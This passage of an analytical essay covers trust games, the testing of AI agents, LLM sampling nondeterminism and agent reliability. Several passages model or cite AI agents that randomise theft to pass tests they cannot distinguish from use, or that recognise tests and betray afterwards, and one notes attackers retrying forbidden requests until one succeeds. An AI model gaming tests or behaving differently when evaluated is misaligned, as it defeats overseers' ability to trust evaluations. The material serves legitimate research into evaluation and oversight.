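The result that seeing the odds is useless in the basic trust game assumes that Alice will accept any program worth trusting at all. Suppose instead that she could commit to examining every program and refusing any that cooperates less than 95 per cent of the time. Bob would send a 95 per cent program and earn 24, and Alice would earn 14, or 12 after paying for the examination. But if she found a program that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, trusting it would earn her 8 and refusing it nothing, so in a single meeting Bob has little reason to believe that she would refuse.

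Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that ruling out such threats limits how widely their results apply. A bank that examines thousands of programs might well refuse a few profitable ones to protect its reputation for strictness.

Committing only to look would help Alice less. If she can foresee actions, committing to examine slightly more than 80 per cent of programs would make Bob cooperate every time and raise her payoff from 17.6 to about 18.4. If she sees only his probabilities, Bob would lower his probability of cooperating to 83.3 per cent however often she looked. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a similar problem in which a client pays an AI agent for work and can inspect the result at a cost. A client that can't commit to an inspection rate will inspect at random only when it is indifferent between inspecting and not, as Alice is in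 equilibrium.

The model also assumes a fixed cost of examination, although Bob may be able to influence it. He could make the code hard to read if he wanted to exploit Alice, or simplify it if he wanted her trust. He could also pay her to examine it, but she might take the money and do a careless job.

### Testing the program instead

Alice might run the program several times instead of reading its probabilities. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user tests the agent once and rejects it if it steals in the test, in which case it gets 0. The agent cannot tell the test from the real task. If it steals with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

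(1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*).

The first factor is the chance of passing the test, and the second is the average payoff afterwards. The best policy is to steal with probability 1/4, which gives a payoff of 9/8. This is the absent-minded driver's problem with stealing in place of turning. By the same calculation, if there were a second test, the best policy would be never to steal.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies such problems with more tests, and notes that an agent with any fixed chance of misbehaving becomes exponentially less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows. A program that betrays Alice one time in six would pass ten independent tests about 16 per cent of the time, and 25 tests about 1 per cent of the time.

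In the basic trust game, suppose Alice trusts the program only if it cooperates in every test. If *c* is its cooperation rate, Bob's expected payoff with *n* tests is *c*ⁿ(100 − 80*c*). His best cooperation rate is 62.5 per cent with one test, 83.3 per cent with two, 93.75 per cent with three and 100 per cent with four. A few tests can therefore give Bob a reason to cooperate fully, which letting Alice read the exact odds could not, because any chance of betrayal now risks losing her trust. This works only if Alice is committed to running the tests. Once she expects Bob to cooperate fully, she can save money by skipping them, and he can then betray her.

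These results depend on the program behaving the same way in tests as in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that test designers have to allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. A program that recognized the tests could cooperate in all four and then betray Alice.

Bob may also have trouble producing the exact odds he wants. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models follow prescribed probabilities closely only when they have an external randomizing tool.

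### Can Alice be sure what she is dealing with?

Knowing a program's code perfectly doesn't help Alice if Bob runs a different program. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he might give her fake code or change the real code after sharing it. An honest Bob might also refuse to share code that contains trade secrets.

Weak verification also makes honesty less rewarding. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who can delegate their decisions to an AI system that is bound to cooperate. Such a system can encourage others to cooperate only if they can see that it is in use. When they can't, its user still sacrifices something by cooperating but gets nothing in return. In the trust game, Bob would similarly have less reason to send a cooperative program if Alice could not confirm that it was the one she would face.

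### When both sides can look

Alice can examine Bob's program, but Bob can't examine Alice. In other work, both players send programs that examine each other. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, since each simulation would contain another. One solution is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating the other, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

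*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that if all the programs can read the same random sequence, they can support any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot support all of these outcomes. In the modified Adversarial Offer, by contrast, shared randomness made the buyer's coin useless.

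Another program's code can be hard to use even when it is freely available. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recalls a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In the newer game, players publish their strategies and a language model carries out the conditions in them. Strategies with similar conditions for cooperating can then recognize each other and cooperate. The paper suggests that when players meet only once, defection may depend as much on what they can see as on the players themselves.

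## How predictable are AI systems that sample their outputs?

Alice could read the odds of Bob's program because it had only a few possible actions. A language model, the kind of program behind most current AI agents, also has a policy, but it gives probabilities for the next small piece of text, and an action such as a refund or a bank transfer takes many pieces.

### From scores to words

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain the process in *The Token Not Taken* using the example of a customer-service agent. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. A network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list. Like a softmax learner, it then gives each token a probability proportional to exp(score/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. The table shows a toy example with four tokens.

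| Next token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A sampler then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, takes a pseudorandom number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. At *T* = 1, the number 0.7 falls just past the first stretch, so the agent escalates the case. The program adds this token to the text and repeats the process. One different token can lead to a different database query, which returns different information, so two runs can differ greatly. At temperature zero, the program skips the random number and takes the token with the highest score.

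The network's calculation is deterministic under controlled conditions. So, as with other pseudorandom programs, someone who has the weights (the numbers the network learned in training), the text, the settings and the seed can predict the output. Without the seed, they can predict only the probabilities.

Even for a predictor that has the model's weights, the probability of an action can be hard to calculate. The probability of one exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the network can compute in a single pass. But many texts can amount to the same action, such as approving a refund. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, too many to find all those that approve the refund and add up their probabilities. The predictor usually has to run the model many times and count how often it approves the refund.

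Ordinary users control much less. OpenRouter, which offers access to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature its customers set. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that OpenAI lets users supply a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" output. A seed also can't stop a web page or a customer record from changing between runs.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

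The same question can get different answers even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

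The variation comes from the server, which processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it affects how the server splits up its sums. Many engineers blamed the variation on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The lab, an AI company, found that this plays no part when a typical model generates text, and that repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

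These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1.

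*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs could diverge even without batching. Its experiments sent requests one at a time, so no other user could affect them. The outputs could diverge when the server reused stored work from an earlier request, because this changed how many tokens it processed at once.

A predictor that has the weights and the seed but doesn't know the server's load can therefore still be wrong. But this doesn't give the agent a reliable way to randomize. An agent that is confident about staying in Damascus will stay there regardless of rounding differences, so Death can still predict its choice and meet it there.

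Engineers can remove the variation, but the system then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers then matched. A test job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports trials of the serving software SGLang in which 50 attempts produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's deterministic mode at about 34 per cent.

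Determinism can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can cut the output of its whole batch by 56 per cent, which may be why companies mostly keep this mode for debugging and verification. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to controlled sizes instead of rewriting every routine, and produces 15 to 324 per cent more output in the same time than the rewritten routines.

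### Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, where the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of the variation in those models' results may come from ordinary sampling.

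If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, this is 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. On the Princeton team's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average scores across tasks range from 0.55 to 0.87. An early version of the team's study scored every mixed result as zero, so its figures were too low. With so few runs, chance can make an agent look more consistent than it is. A task that it passes half the time will score 0.2 on average, not 0, because some sets of five runs split four to one or five to none.

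Consistency has improved much less than accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and a consistency of 0.761 for that 2024 model. The matching page, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, reports 79.5 per cent and 0.829 for the 2026 model. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, since an agent that reliably fails also scores well on consistency. But a score of 0.829 means GPT-5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for somewhere between 18 and 27 per cent of the tasks.

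Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how predictable it is. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. One always completes the same 80 per cent of tasks, so it has an 80 per cent chance of completing a randomly chosen task five times in a row. The other has an 80 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, so its chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them to it, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

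### What a clean test record proves

Failures too rare to appear in five runs can still matter when an agent is widely used. If an agent fails with probability *r* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 1,000 runs, this chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.3 per cent. A tester who sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

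An agent that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 99 per cent chance of passing the 1,000-run test, but will still fail about ten times in a million uses. Showing that an agent's failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sending one prompt 1,000 times to a fully deterministic system produces the same output 1,000 times, so it tests the system only once.

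In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by calculating the probability that each query produces a particular harmful text. The network gives the probability of every token, so they can detect a one-in-a-billion chance in a single pass, without sampling outputs until the text appears.

The queries with the highest probabilities cause much of the risk, so the method extrapolates how these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the text, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. It therefore predicts a chance of about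 one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the team fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and earlier versions of both from before safety training. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

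The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new applications. Even the largest of these comparisons used far fewer queries than the billions that popular models receive.

A forecast of the worst query can also understate the total risk, because small chances add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful text, the chance of at least one such text is 86 per cent.

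### Can a language model toss a coin?

The sampler gives a language model a built-in source of pseudorandom numbers, so to follow a stated mixed strategy, the network only has to assign each token the probability that the strategy specifies. For example, a model told to answer J with probability 1/4 and F otherwise should assign J a probability of 1/4.

Models are bad at matching the probabilities they are told to use. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested six models from 2026 on nine probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent, starting a new conversation for each choice. When the models reasoned before answering, their choice frequencies were off by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. Four of the six always picked the likelier option when the odds were uneven, so anyone who had read the instruction could predict the choice. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3.8's error compared with answering immediately.

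An example in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) suggests why. Asked to output 1 with probability 0.75, Llama 3.1 proposed flipping three coins and answering 0 only if all three came up heads. This method would give 1 with probability 7/8. The model had no coins, so it assumed a result of "tails, heads, tails" and answered 1. A model's reasoning may settle the answer before the model writes it. The paper proposes a different prompting method that reduces the bias.

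Showing models their earlier choices brings some averages closer to the target but creates new patterns. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemma 4 was told to make ten choices in a row, with one option at probability 1/3. It picked that option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent draws would do so in about 12. At even odds, all 48 of its sequences contained five of each option, so an opponent who had seen nine choices could have predicted the tenth every time.

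Without a tool that returns random numbers, a language model told to cooperate 88.2 per cent of the time in the trust game might well cooperate every time. The tool solves most of this problem. It reduced the average error to between 0.9 and 3 points, about as small as exact randomizing would produce in samples of that size.

A model that has the tool may not use it. In the same study, models played a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, the first player picks each option half the time, even if the prize for matching on one of them is raised, because the opponent would respond by choosing that option less often. But when the prize was eight times the base amount, the models picked that option 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of people did the same. An opponent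 who expects this earns a third more than in equilibrium.

Some models worked out the correct mixture but did not follow it. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be tossing a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one," and took the tempting option. When the tool was available, Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of choices in the version without a special prize, but in only 7 per cent when the prize was larger. Averaged over all versions of the game, an opponent could still earn 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, drew numbers for most of their choices, and the study found no clear way to profit from them.

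Overall averages can hide this predictability. In all 1,440 replies to the version without a special prize, Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt. Because the study listed each option first equally often, Gemma 4 picked each one half the time, as it should. A predictor that knew only this average would have thought the choices were random, even though seeing the prompt was enough to predict every one.

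### Should deployed agents be deterministic?

Supporters of determinism want to reproduce what an agent did. If a deterministic agent deletes a database, an investigator can rerun the agent under the same conditions and look for the cause. Developers can also check whether a repair worked without wondering if the agent had a lucky run. Rabanser and colleagues point out that regulators already require flight software to behave deterministically. They describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two, which would expose the airline to complaints and perhaps lawsuits from customers in identical situations.

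Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite. They say that a model is a probability distribution over answers, and that testing only one answer per prompt hides its rare failures. They also warn that if an attacker's prompt defeats a deterministic system once, it will work every time. They would prefer that developers keep the distribution of answers stable and make sure that sampling doesn't compromise safety or change an answer's basic meaning.

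Attackers can exploit sampling by repeating a request until it succeeds. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Against a deterministic system, repeating the same request achieves nothing, so the attacker has to keep changing the wording. Once a wording works, however, it works every time, which makes the first success much more valuable to someone who wants to repeat it.

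Running many copies of an agent raises a similar trade-off. Suppose a million copies receive the same unusual input. If each samples independently and has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, about 10,000 will make it. If the copies are deterministic, either all of them will make the error or none will. Independent errors are also easier to catch by repetition. The majority of three sampled runs would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, while three deterministic runs would all give the same answer. But an error that occurs every time is easier to find in testing and to fix.

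Sampling doesn't guarantee that copies of a model will choose differently. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* kept making the same choices under normal sampling. The study warns that if many people delegate decisions to one model, an opponent who learns to predict one copy may be able to exploit the rest, much as the seller in the Adversarial Offer profits from any buyer she can predict.

The best policy also depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is useful in a brainstorming tool, and that a person who reviews an agent's suggestions can catch an inconsistent one. An agent that acts without review lacks that safeguard.

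An operator can avoid much of the conflict by giving each run a fresh, secret seed and recording it. Outsiders then can't foresee the draws, but an investigator can reproduce the run afterwards. Reproducing the run also requires serving software that removes the effects of batching, and a record of everything the agent received from websites and other tools. *CoRun* is designed to keep sampled choices the same whatever other requests the server is handling, so removing the effects of batching is feasible. The operator must keep these records private until the run is over.
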